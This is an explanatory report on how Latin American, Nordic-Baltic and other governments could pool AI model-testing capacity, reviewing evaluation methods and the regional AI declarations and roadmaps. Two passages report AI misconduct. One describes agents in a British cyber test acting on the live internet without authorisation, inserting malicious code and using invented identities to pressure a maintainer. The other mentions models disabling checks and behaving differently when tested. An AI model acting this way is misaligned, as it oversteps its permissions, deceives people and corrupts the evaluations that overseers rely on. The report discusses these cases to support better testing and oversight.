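# Latin American, Nordic-Baltic and other regional efforts to build shared AI evaluation capacity

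## What would countries need to share in order to test AI systems together?

AI evaluation means testing an AI model to measure what it can do and how it behaves. The companies that build the models do most of this work. Since 2023 some governments have done it too, through public bodies usually called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, was the first. Most countries have nothing comparable and would struggle to build it alone, because experienced testers are scarce, a few companies control the strongest models, and each new release makes the previous results outdated.

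Neighbouring countries could share the work of testing AI systems. The European Union, the African Union and ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states) are the obvious groups to organise this, but others have also shown interest. Latin American and Caribbean governments have held ministerial summits on AI ethics since 2023, when the first produced the Santiago Declaration. The Nordic and Baltic countries cooperate on digital policy, and regional development banks fund AI programmes. Official texts on AI cooperation use words like "assessment" and "capacity" for very different activities, and only some of those activities would help anyone find out whether a given model can do something dangerous, such as write working malware.

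### What a model evaluation is

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a chatbot model correctly answers questions about dengue in Spanish. Doctors write 300 multiple-choice questions, a technician gives each one to the model under the same settings, and a script counts the right answers. A model that gets 240 right scores 80%. With 300 questions, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, so a rival model that scores 78% may be just as good. The ministry could need several thousand questions to tell which is better.

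The example above is a small model evaluation, and a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, like the one it uses, is called a benchmark. The fullest official guide to running such a test is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which ten governments' evaluation bodies completed in July 2026. It recommends that testers decide what they want to measure, and why, before they choose any questions. They should then check that the questions measure it, do a small trial run before the full test, keep full logs and report the uncertainty in their results. When answers are free text, another language model often marks them, and the testers have to compare its marks with human ones on a sample.

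A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It can use many of the same tools as a test of Spanish or bias. But while those tests are mostly meant to show how a model treats ordinary users, here testers want to find the most that a determined person could get out of it. When the model refuses to answer, they learn something about its safeguards but very little about its knowledge. They therefore try to draw the ability out by rewording prompts, letting the model reason for longer or switching safeguards off where the developer allows it. This is called elicitation, and it is easy to do badly. The International Network warns against tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen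 until the end.

Test sets also differ in how safely they can be published. The dengue questions are harmless to publish, apart from the risk that a future model trains on them, but a set of questions about pathogens may be hazardous in itself. Canada's institute has argued for being open about aims and methods but withholding chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber test data, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

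The tests can also go wrong in ways that a quiz cannot. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents (models that use tools and act on their own) took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a British cyber evaluation. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The British institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively watching it. Unlike the dengue test, this sort of test requires sealed-off computers and people to monitor them.

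The Network's guide leaves out most of this harder work. It covers automated tests that use existing questions, on the reasoning that new evaluators will probably begin there. It does not cover tests of agents, red-teaming (in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave), or studies of whether a model makes a human user more capable at some task. A region starting from nothing could follow the whole guide and still have only the first part of a dangerous-capability programme.

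### Readiness, impact and evaluation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published two assessment methodologies in 2023 to help governments carry out its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Neither involves running a test on a model.

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) assesses a country on five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technical. A consultant or research organisation collects answers to its questions with a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. Some answers describe policy, such as whether the national AI strategy has a budget, and others are statistics, such as AI doctorates per head, the distance to the nearest data centre and the share of people with electricity. The result is a country report and a roadmap of laws and institutions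 to build or improve. UNESCO says it does not aim to rank countries. In Chile, UNESCO spent a year on the assessment with the government and a consultancy, Foresight, and made recommendations for updating the national AI policy and developing governance institutions.

UNESCO's readiness reports are loosely connected to testing. UNESCO counts the ability to assess AI systems as part of the national capacity it hopes to strengthen, so a report might well show that a country has no evaluators, but the country would still have none afterwards.

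UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) covers one AI system in one setting, typically a system that a public agency is considering buying. Officials describe the system, explain why they need AI for the job, and check that nobody intends to use it for social scoring or mass surveillance. Then, for each of several principles, including safety, fairness and privacy, they rate possible harms by severity, reach, likelihood and how fully the harm could be repaired. The result is a completed questionnaire with a list of countermeasures, which UNESCO encourages governments to publish.

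Some of the questions require officials to say whether anyone tested the system before use, how robust it was, and whether its accuracy differed between groups of people. To answer, officials rely on tests that someone else has run. UNESCO accepts that buyers will often lack the information and suggests sending parts of the questionnaire to bidders, so the seller may be vouching for its own product. A ministry with access to independent evaluators could check those answers. Impact assessments therefore give governments a good reason to want evaluation capacity, but don't provide it.

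A model evaluation runs a model on a set of test items and produces scores, along with the logs they are based on. A regional programme that has never produced such scores and logs has not tested a model, even if its documents describe its work as evaluation.

### What a testing programme runs on

A university group with a grant can run a test once, but testing each important new model as it appears requires staff, test material, computing power, access to models, a mandate and a recurring budget. A programme can fail if it lacks any one of these.

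It takes skilled staff to notice when a score is wrong. Models sometimes find the answers online, disable the checks they are supposed to pass, or behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. People discover this by reading transcripts and investigating odd results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call technical staff the British institute's most critical asset and credit the institute with attracting them despite paying less than the private sector.

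Evaluators without their own test material depend on public benchmarks, which become less useful over time. Models may have seen the questions in training, in which case a high score means little, or the best models may all score near the top, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. Regions also have reason to write their own tests because of language and culture. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) records that members of the International Network agree a model's safeguards may work differently from one language and culture to another. A test in English could easily miss a failure in Guaraní or Latvian, and the institutes of large English-speaking countries are unlikely to look for it.

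Simple tests need little computing power. Putting the 300 dengue questions to ten models five times each produces only 15,000 short answers. Much more is needed when models reason at length or work for hours as agents, or when testers host a model on their own machines. Compressing a model to fit cheaper hardware may change how well it performs, so a low score could reflect the hardware rather than the model. A programme without enough computing power ends up running fewer or weaker tests than its questions require.

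Access is the hardest component to buy. Without it, testers get a model only when the public does, and with the same restrictions. Even the British institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that the institute regained access only after 17 days. Since this happened to one of the best-connected testing bodies in the world, a new regional group should probably not count on seeing closed models before release.

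A regional effort could plan around open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as capable at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing open models therefore gives a slightly late but fairly informative picture of what the strongest systems can do, without developers having to grant access.

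A mandate is the authority to test, together with a rule about what happens after a test. Without one, nobody has to act on a worrying result. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own AI Security Institute, and Wählisch argues that the government must settle which authority can demand corrective action once researchers find a serious threat. The British institute cannot require a company to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. It also has a reason to soften its criticism, since a developer it criticises too sharply might deny it future access.

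Countries would need a recurring budget, because a single grant will pay for a benchmark but not for replacing it after the questions leak or for testing new models. Without recurring money, the staff leave and the results become outdated. Wählisch also wants stable funding because governments change their minds. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and put more weight on national security and American competitiveness in its mission.

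Small countries can make better use of scarce resources even without more money. According to the AI Security Institute, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises testers with limited resources to first work out what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and run deeper ones only where those find a signal.

### How far countries can pool the work

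Pooling is any arrangement in which several countries share one or more of the six components. The least demanding form is a joint declaration, which on its own shares none of them. On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to creating a public repository that could hold benchmarking tools and red-teaming protocols. A working repository would be a shared resource, but at the time of signing it had only been promised. Finland and Norway signed, but no Latin American government did.

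The next thing countries could share is information. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which they share information on frontier AI risks and good evaluation practice. They are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Sharing information makes existing staff better at their jobs, but it does much less for a country that has no testers to receive it.

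Countries begin to save each other work when they share tools. The British institute gives away Inspect, a software framework that sends questions to models, handles errors and logs the results, and several other national institutes use it. Singapore's Moonshot is similar, and both come with many public benchmarks. Any government can download them without signing an agreement, so a regional group would add little by commissioning new testing software and more by writing questions in its own languages about its own laws and institutions.

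In a joint test, several countries run the same questions on the same models under an agreed protocol and compare their results, as the International Network has done in several languages. Each participant needs staff and computing power at the same time as the others. They also have to agree on details such as scoring and prompts. The International Network recommends always using identical scoring rules, but allows prompts to vary between models when the goal is to measure each model's best performance.

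The most demanding arrangement is a standing body with permanent staff, its own money and authority to test on behalf of all its members. Only this arrangement pools all six components. Test questions are easy to copy, though each copy raises the risk of a leak, and governments can hire people and rent computers together if they are willing to pay. Access and a mandate are harder to pool. Developers, and to some extent the US government, decide who gets access, and a mandate normally comes from national law, so each member would have to give the body its powers separately.

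### Who belongs to the International Network

The International Network is the main group of governments that already do this work. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, chaired by the United States, with three priorities: the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems, according to the American National Standards Institute's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name and adopted the current one, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they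 completed the guide to automated testing.

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Security Institute lists the same ten in its account of the Seoul meeting. None is Latin American. Denmark, Finland, Sweden, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania take part only through the EU's seat, and Norway and Iceland, which are outside the EU, have no seat. France has its own seat even though it is in the EU, so EU membership does not rule out a separate seat for a Nordic or Baltic country. Kenya's membership suggests that a country can join without being home to a leading AI developer. Non-members can read the guide and download the tools, but the members decide what the Network tests together.

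## What did governments promise in the Santiago and Montevideo declarations?

Latin America has no seat in the International Network, but its governments have set up their own AI forum. Ministers and senior officials adopted a declaration in Santiago in October 2023 and another in Montevideo a year later, together with a work plan called the Roadmap. Between the two meetings, Colombia hosted a separate ministerial meeting in Cartagena. The resulting texts are mostly about ethics, rights and development, but a few clauses touch on things that a testing programme would need, such as computing power and supervision.

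### Santiago, October 2023

In May 2022, UNESCO and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, signed a letter of intent for a Regional AI Ethics Council made up of national and local governments. According to CAF (2022), the council would help governments apply UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by developing methodologies, guidelines and training programmes. It would have been an advisory body, with no role in examining AI models.

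The idea reached ministers 17 months later. Chile's science ministry organised a summit in Santiago with UNESCO and CAF on 23 and 24 October 2023, and 20 countries signed its *Declaración de Santiago* (2023). InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the signatories as Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela. Bolivia, Haiti and Panama are not on the list.

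Chile's main purpose was diplomatic. Its science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, told La Región Hoy and other media that the aim was to give the region a common voice on AI. The United Nations was due to present a proposal on AI governance by December, and Etcheverry said it would be historic for Latin America to join the discussions as a bloc, because the region had not been part of them before. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) reports her remarks.

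Much of the declaration therefore sets out common positions. It opens with fourteen paragraphs of reasons for acting, followed by eleven "proclamations" on what countries should do and a short list of decisions. The ministers took their principles from the UNESCO Recommendation, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that they included all ten. The study also notes that, unlike the EU's AI Act, ASEAN's guide and the African Union's strategy, the declaration does not sort AI systems by risk. Risk categories can help a regulator decide which systems to examine most closely, though they do not replace testing.

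The Spanish text uses the word *evaluación*, which can mean either "assessment" or "evaluation". In the first proclamation, it appears in the names of UNESCO's readiness and ethical impact methodologies, which governments are to take into account when they write AI policy. Neither methodology involves running a model. In one of the opening paragraphs, ministers also call due diligence and evaluation part of a "minimum ethical framework" for everyone who designs, develops or uses AI, including private companies. This could cover testing a model for harmful behaviour, but the ministers leave the requirement to each country's own laws and do not specify who would do the evaluating, or how.

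The proclamations on evidence and computing come a little closer to evaluation capacity. Ministers wanted countries to produce more evidence and disaggregated metrics on how AI affects society. Such metrics might show, for example, how many jobs automation removes in each age group, but they measure society rather than a model. Ministers also called it advisable to share infrastructure and computing capacity. This is the only place in the declaration where governments favour pooling one of the six components, and they committed no machines or money and set no date.

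The decisions at the end are more concrete. Ministers set up a Working Group "with a view to" creating an Intergovernmental Council on AI for Latin America and the Caribbean, to strengthen the region's capacities. They elected Chile to lead the group, asked it to call a working meeting in the first half of 2024, and promised that each country would name a focal point, an official responsible for the matter. They set no deadline for the Council and did not describe its powers, staff or budget. This left open whether it would be an adviser, as CAF and UNESCO had imagined in 2022, or a body with technical staff that could one day test models.

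The governments also agreed only to consider asking ("evaluar solicitar") UNESCO and CAF to accompany the Working Group for two years. The declaration thanks the two organisations for "technical and financial support", but this refers to their help with the summit itself. CAF's president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, said that the bank would accompany the process, but the remarks that Radio Nuevo Mundo published do not include a sum.

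Two other declarations have similar names. In November 2024 the Ministerial Conference on the Information Society in Latin America and the Caribbean adopted a *Santiago Declaration* (2024), which approves a broad digital agenda called eLAC2026. ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, is the agenda's secretariat. This declaration is separate from the process that began in 2023. An earlier "Montevideo Declaration" came from researchers rather than ministers. More than 100 specialists signed it, according to Mediabanco, at the March 2023 meeting of Khipu, a Latin American AI gathering (KHIPU, 2025). The Santiago ministers drew on it when they wrote that the region's people should take part in AI research and development, and not merely supply raw data and low-value manual labelling.

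### Cartagena, August 2024

On 8 and 9 August 2024, ministers and officials from 17 countries met in Cartagena, Colombia, and agreed the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024). Fourteen of the 17 had signed in Santiago, and Curaçao, Guyana and Panama were new. El Salvador, Jamaica, Mexico, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Venezuela had signed in Santiago but did not join the Cartagena declaration. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI policies, counts the declaration as part of the wider regional process, but its *Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2026) notes that the agreement did not come from one of the formal UNESCO summits.

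The Cartagena ministers met partly to prepare for other meetings. Governments were due to adopt the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, in September, and the ministers wanted the region's interests represented. They promised to seek coordinated positions in international AI forums. They also acknowledged the Working Group and expected the Montevideo summit to consolidate the regional effort.

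The governments mostly promised each other information. They would exchange knowledge, good practice and other resources that their own laws allowed them to share, on matters including infrastructure, computing capacity and scientific advances. They would also share their experience of setting up AI centres and laboratories and of using AI in the public sector. Like the partnership between Britain and Canada, such exchanges mainly help countries that already have experts.

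The Cartagena ministers also saw value in standardised diagnostics, and named UNESCO's readiness methodology and a similar one from the UN Development Programme. Both assess countries rather than AI models. The ministers included a clause on exchanging good practice for building general-purpose and advanced models in Spanish and Portuguese, with data that reflect the region's cultures, but they did not mention testing. The clause is still more relevant to a future testing programme than the diagnostics are, because a group that builds such a model needs test questions in those languages to find out whether it works. The same questions would show how well American or Chinese models handle Spanish and Portuguese.

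Cuba attached a reservation to the paragraph that thanked supporting organisations, among them CAF, the European Union, the Inter-American Development Bank and the Organization of American States. It objected that some of them do not represent every country in the region. The reservation did not stop the declaration, but a plan to place a shared testing body inside an existing organisation could face a similar objection.

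### Montevideo, October 2024

The second summit of the ministerial process took place in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024. UNESCO and CAF organised it with Agesic, Uruguay's electronic government agency. The programme, CAF's *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set aside 40 minutes for presenting the Roadmap and forming thematic groups, and 15 minutes for approving the declaration and agreeing where to meet next, so officials had evidently done most of the negotiating beforehand.

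It is harder to establish which countries endorsed the Montevideo declaration than which endorsed the Santiago one. The *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) has no list of countries. Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*, an account by a company that attended, reports that more than 20 countries were present. The OECD's *Declaración de Santiago* entry, which also covers the later meetings, lists only 15 for Montevideo: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. Argentina is missing, although it signed in both Santiago and Cartagena and the Montevideo programme listed an Argentine undersecretary as a speaker on the first day. Argentina may have declined to endorse the text, or the OECD's list may be incomplete.

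The ministers confirmed the Working Group as a "space for permanent dialogue", told it to write its own terms of reference, and put it in charge of coordinating the Roadmap. They also decided to hold the summit every year to follow progress. Uruguay took over the leadership from Chile.

The Montevideo declaration did not mention the Intergovernmental Council, and it made permanent the Working Group that Santiago had created to prepare the Council. At the third summit, in Santo Domingo in June 2026, governments again made the Working Group the permanent coordinating body, according to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). This is probably a loss for evaluation, though that judgement is speculative. Focal points who meet periodically can coordinate other people's work, but testing models requires an organisation that can employ people and sign agreements with developers.

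The Montevideo declaration went further than the Santiago declaration on outside support. Ministers thanked UNESCO and CAF for offering to continue as the Working Group's technical secretary. They also recorded the two organizations' commitment to give technical and financial assistance for carrying out the Roadmap, but gave no figure. The ministers stressed each country's power to set policies according to its own interests and priorities. They wanted every country in the region to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment so that the results could be combined into a regional diagnosis.

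### The eleven products of the 2024-2025 Roadmap

The summit's *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) is the most practical of these documents. It has five lines of action: governance and regulation, skills and the future of work, protection of vulnerable groups, environment, and infrastructure. It lists eleven "products" under these headings. Countries were to complete them within 12 months, except for one on data governance that needed longer. The Working Group would review progress twice a year and report to the summits.

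The table compares each product with the six components of evaluation capacity.

| Product | Planned output | Closest component |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Governance models | Map of the region's AI rules and governance mechanisms | Mandate, as background |
| 1.2 Regulatory method | Method for designing AI rules and supervising compliance | Mandate |
| 1.3 Disinformation | Subgroup of national institutions to exchange practice and develop joint initiatives | None |
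| 2.1 AI literacy | Framework of skills for the general population | None |
| 2.2 Workshops | Training for government leaders and decision makers | None: the trainees are not testers |
| 3.1 Women in AI | Regional exchange and a guide to gender in digital policy | None |
| 3.2 Discrimination | Study of racism and bias, focused on AI in public security | Test material, as a source of topics |
| 4.1 Disasters and environment | Guide to using AI for resilience and conservation | None |
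| 4.2 Environmental risks | Study of AI's water use, power use and emissions | None |
| 5.1 Computing | Study of demand for high-performance computing, with options for sharing and financing it | Computing power |
| 5.2 Data governance | Guidelines on data for training algorithms | Test material, indirectly |

None of the products covers model testing, access to models, training for evaluators or a recurring budget for evaluations. Product 1.2, on regulation, and product 5.1, on computing, come closest.

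Product 1.2 is a method for designing AI rules and supervising compliance with them. As with the rest of the Roadmap, the region's governments and the Working Group were to lead the work, and UNESCO and CAF would help countries that needed support applying the method. If a government used it to write a law requiring medical chatbots to reach a certain accuracy in Spanish, an inspector could check compliance by reading the company's own test report, or by demanding access to the chatbot and running an independent test. The Roadmap's description fits either approach, but only the second requires evaluation capacity.

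Even so, product 1.2 could matter a good deal for pooling evaluation capacity. If ten countries each write their own rules, they may end up with incompatible powers to test. If they followed a common method that included a duty to provide access for testing, one evaluation could serve several regulators, but that would depend on details the Roadmap leaves open. The product also includes annual reports on how countries are using UNESCO's readiness and ethical impact methodologies. These reports would not contain model scores.

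Product 5.1 follows up on the Santiago ministers' wish to share computing. It was to produce a study of current and potential demand, existing initiatives, what would make shared use of computing centres possible, and ways to finance them. The Roadmap's reasons are that the region invests little in cloud computing and has few computing centres, and that governments want to strengthen research and develop AI applications that suit local needs. The Roadmap does not list testing among the uses, though the same machines could run tests.

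A study is a sensible first step before anyone spends money on a supercomputer. But computing power is not the most urgent shortage for a region new to evaluation, because simple tests like the dengue quiz need very little of it. A large shared facility would become important later, for tests that need more computing power, and by then the region would also need people who know how to run those tests.

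The other products have weaker links to testing. A study of discrimination in public security might identify failures to test for, such as a face-recognition system that makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people, but researchers would still have to turn such findings into test items and obtain the systems. Product 5.2 is about training data, but clearer rules on sharing data lawfully would also help anyone assembling a test set from, for example, medical records. The workshops for decision makers might persuade ministers to fund testing, though none of these benefits was among the stated aims.

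The list probably looks this way partly because of how the countries chose it. They consulted each other, set priorities, and considered whether each product was feasible, timely and likely to get technical assistance. UNESCO and CAF provided that assistance, and their previous contributions to the process were mainly methodologies, policy guides and advice. An evaluation laboratory would have been hard to set up within the 12-month timetable, and neither sponsor had one to offer. But a small benchmark would have been feasible, since a few universities could write several hundred questions and run them on some open-weight models well within a year.

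### What the critics wanted and what the process was for

Four months after the Roadmap's approval, Maia Levy Daniel, a researcher at the University of San Andrés in Argentina, criticised it in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* (Levy Daniel, 2025). She praised its practical approach and its specific, actionable terms, which she contrasted with vague principles. But she found that it does not address AI safety and has no mechanism to ensure that countries keep to what they have agreed.

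She is right about safety, at least on testing. The Roadmap uses phrases such as "safe and responsible use", but none of its products is meant to test whether a model is safe. Her idea of safety covers more than dangerous capabilities. It includes misleading answers that models give in Spanish, and the use of Latin Americans' personal data for training in countries where legal protection is weaker than in the EU. She proposed that the region take part in the international network of AI safety institutes, and that governments consider regional institutes, because few countries in the Global Majority (roughly, the world outside the rich countries) have the resources of those in the North.

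Her point about adherence needs more qualification. The Roadmap's only check is a twice-yearly review by the Working Group, in which the governments review their own work. A country that does nothing faces no penalty. This would be a serious weakness in a treaty on common rules, but it matters less for joint testing, because five willing countries could write questions and run them without requiring anyone else to join.

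Levy Daniel also warned that new governments in the region often discard what their predecessors agreed. This is a particular problem for evaluation, because a programme that needs money every year can collapse when one important contributor leaves. Governments also disagree about what they want from AI policy. When she wrote, Brazil appeared to favour regulation, while Argentina's government was promoting a lack of regulation to attract investors.

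The participants had reasons for pursuing other aims. In Santiago, ministers listed threats to work, privacy and democracy, and warned that AI could deepen discrimination and inequality within and between countries. They also complained that developing countries had been absent from or poorly represented in global decisions about technology. The Roadmap cites a 2020 estimate that automation threatens more than 25% of jobs in the region, compared with an average of 14% across the OECD. A labour minister may well consider a skills programme more urgent than testing whether the latest model can write malware.

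UNESCO has defended the emphasis in similar terms. Gisselle Burbano, who leads its AI ethics work in the region, told SciDev.Net in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) that Latin America and the Caribbean is among the most unequal regions in the world, and that AI could widen or narrow the gaps depending on how countries govern it. She said adoption often moves faster than institutions can regulate, which leaves women, Indigenous and Afro-Caribbean communities, informal workers and children particularly exposed. UNESCO's most important indicator is how many countries turn their commitments into public policies.

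Governments never promised to test models, so by that standard the lack of testing does not break a promise. But officials cannot establish several of the harms that worried them without running models. To learn whether a chatbot gives worse advice in Guaraní than in Spanish, or how readily it writes false voting instructions, someone has to give it the same requests many times and count the results. Ministers could have added a small test of this kind to the discrimination study or the disinformation subgroup's work. Instead, they asked for a written report on discrimination, and for an exchange of good practice and unspecified joint initiatives on disinformation.

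## What has the ministerial process delivered since Montevideo?

Governments were due to finish most of the Montevideo Roadmap's eleven products by about October 2025, but ministers did not meet to review the results until June 2026. There is still no sign of a public version of either the method for supervising compliance with AI rules or the study of shared computing, the two products closest to evaluation. At the June meeting, in Santo Domingo, ministers approved a second Roadmap, for 2026-2027. It includes a regional group of specialists on disinformation, the closest the process has come to a shared body of experts.

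### The eleven products

On paper, the products should be easy to track. According to the Spanish text of the Roadmap, *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024), governments would agree a schedule with intermediate milestones. The Working Group's twice-yearly checks would mean about three reviews before the Santo Domingo summit. The publication rules are much looser. Countries were to post their national AI policies, programmes and projects on UNESCO's online observatory and give "visibility" to activities under the Roadmap, but the rules did not explicitly require anyone to publish the finished products or the reviews.

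This may be why the results are hard to trace. Governments may have finished the supervision method and the computing study and circulated them privately, or they may have stopped work on them. Either way, regulators and universities have no public findings from them to use. For example, it is still unclear whether inspectors who followed the supervision method would run any tests themselves.

The status of the other nine products is unclear. According to the OECD, the ministers in Santo Domingo valued the results of the first Roadmap and credited it with progress in developing regional instruments for AI governance. The OECD's summary does not name these instruments or match them to products. Governments could have completed some products, such as the workshops for decision makers, without leaving much of a public record.

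The second Roadmap offers some indirect evidence, because several of its outputs look like continuations of earlier products.

| 2024-2025 product | Closest output in the 2026-2027 Roadmap |
|---|---|
| 1.3 Disinformation subgroup | Regional group of specialists and a response playbook |
| 3.1 Women in AI | Open online course on gender and AI |
| 5.1 Computing study | Studies and workshops on technological infrastructure |
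| 5.2 Data governance guidelines | Regional data infrastructure standard, and work on data sandboxes |

The other seven products have no obvious successor among the outputs that the OECD names, although its list may be incomplete. A successor could mean that governments finished the first product and built on it, or that they carried unfinished work into the next plan. The computing item looks more like unfinished work. After the first study, the natural next step would be to choose one of its options for sharing and financing machines. Governments have instead planned more studies, perhaps on different questions.

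Some of the information the computing study was meant to gather is available elsewhere. Índice Latam (2025), the Latin American AI index whose 2023 edition the Roadmap cites, compares high-performance computing across the region. Brazil has more than 121,000 teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second), Argentina has 8,582 and Mexico has 7,235. The index puts Brazil's share of the regional total at over 90%, but Brazil has only about 88% of the total for these three countries alone. Either way, a scheme to share the region's existing supercomputers would depend on Brazil letting other countries use its machines.

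The index finds that GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, are spread more evenly relative to population, and describes this as an opening for smaller economies such as Uruguay, Costa Rica and Colombia. This is probably the more useful finding for testing, because a single server with a few GPUs can run many open-weight models. A small country could start testing without waiting for a regional supercomputer.

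### The late summit and the missing Council

In Montevideo, ministers agreed to meet every year. The 20 participating countries unanimously chose the Dominican Republic as the next host, according to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024). In mid-September 2025, Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) still gave the dates as 2 and 3 October. The summit took place on 25 and 26 June 2026, and the reason for the delay is unclear. The first two summits were held 12 months apart, in October 2023 and October 2024, and the third came almost 21 months after the second.

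The delay weakened the Roadmap's main check on governments, since the Working Group was to present its reviews at the summits. An October 2025 summit would have come just as the 12 months ended. Such a delay would do even more harm to a testing programme that relied on these meetings for decisions, because developers release several generations of models in 21 months.

The Intergovernmental Council does not seem to exist. Ministers created the Working Group in the *Declaración de Santiago* with a view to setting up the Council. *Unpacking the Declaración de Santiago*, a 2025 blog post by the AI auditing company BABL AI, said that efforts to put a regional AI council into operation were under way, but this is weak evidence. Ministers meeting in Santo Domingo the following year strengthened the Working Group instead. According to the OECD, they made it the permanent body for monitoring the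 Roadmap, updating its outputs and coordinating with other regional and international networks. Governments may never have formally abandoned the Council, but in practice the Working Group has taken its place.

The Working Group's leadership rotates. Uruguay, which took over from Chile in Montevideo, still held the chair in 2025, according to a resolution by the Uruguayan president's office (Presidencia de Uruguay). The Dominican Republic has the presidency for 2026-2027, as DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports. Rotation gives smaller countries a turn and works well enough for a committee of officials, but a team of testers could not easily move its staff and computers to a new capital every year or two. It would need a more permanent base, such as a university or a national agency.

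### What ministers agreed in Santo Domingo

More than 20 countries approved the Santo Domingo Declaration, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. The new Roadmap keeps the five lines of action from the first one and again gives countries 12 months, which would put the deadline at around June 2027. The OECD describes the Roadmap as a move from planning to implementation. UNESCO similarly credits governments with agreeing on concrete priorities and strengthening their structures for cooperation in *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026).

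The playbook and the course are among the more concrete priorities, since a small team could plausibly finish them in a year and outsiders could check whether they exist. "Studies and workshops" are easier to complete but harder to judge. The OECD names no specific output on the environment, although it remains one of the five lines.

The open online course will teach people to take account of gender in AI work, although *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* describes it as a course on AI skills, with separate training on including gender perspectives in public policy. Under either description, students would learn about policy or general skills rather than how to design a test, elicit a model's abilities or read its logs, so the course would not train evaluators.

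The regional data infrastructure standard could be more useful. Court records in Colombia and Paraguay, for example, may use different formats and categories. If both countries followed a common standard, researchers could combine the records without reorganising them and build a larger test set for a legal chatbot at lower cost. They would still have to write the questions and agree on the right answers.

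The work on data sandboxes may be the most directly relevant to testing. A data sandbox is usually a controlled environment in which approved people can work with sensitive data without taking copies away. Suppose Peru's health ministry put anonymised patient records in one. Researchers could install an open-weight model there, ask it to suggest diagnoses, and compare its answers with those of the patients' doctors. This would be a real evaluation, and no developer could train a future model on the records because they never left the sandbox.

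A closed model would be harder to test this way, because it normally runs on computers that its developer controls. The researchers would have to send the records out of the sandbox or persuade the developer to install the model inside it. For now, though, the Roadmap promises only studies and workshops on sandboxes, and the OECD does not mention testing AI models as a purpose of the sandboxes.

More than 20 countries approved a second "Santo Domingo declaration" in early October 2026, at the ninth ministerial meeting on digital government in the Americas, according to Despertar Matinal's *Más de 20 naciones aprueban la Declaración Ministerial de Santo Domingo* (2026). That meeting belongs to a separate series, and its declaration did not update the June one. Acento's *República Dominicana impulsa una nueva etapa de transformación digital* (2026) reports that officials from the Organization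 of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank took part in the October meeting.

### Could the disinformation group become a technical team?

The first Roadmap's disinformation subgroup was meant for national institutions. According to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, the new Regional Group of Specialists in Disinformation and Artificial Intelligence will instead bring together technical specialists, academics and representatives of international organisations to monitor disinformation, produce evidence and develop practical tools for a coordinated response. The playbook is also meant for disinformation incidents.

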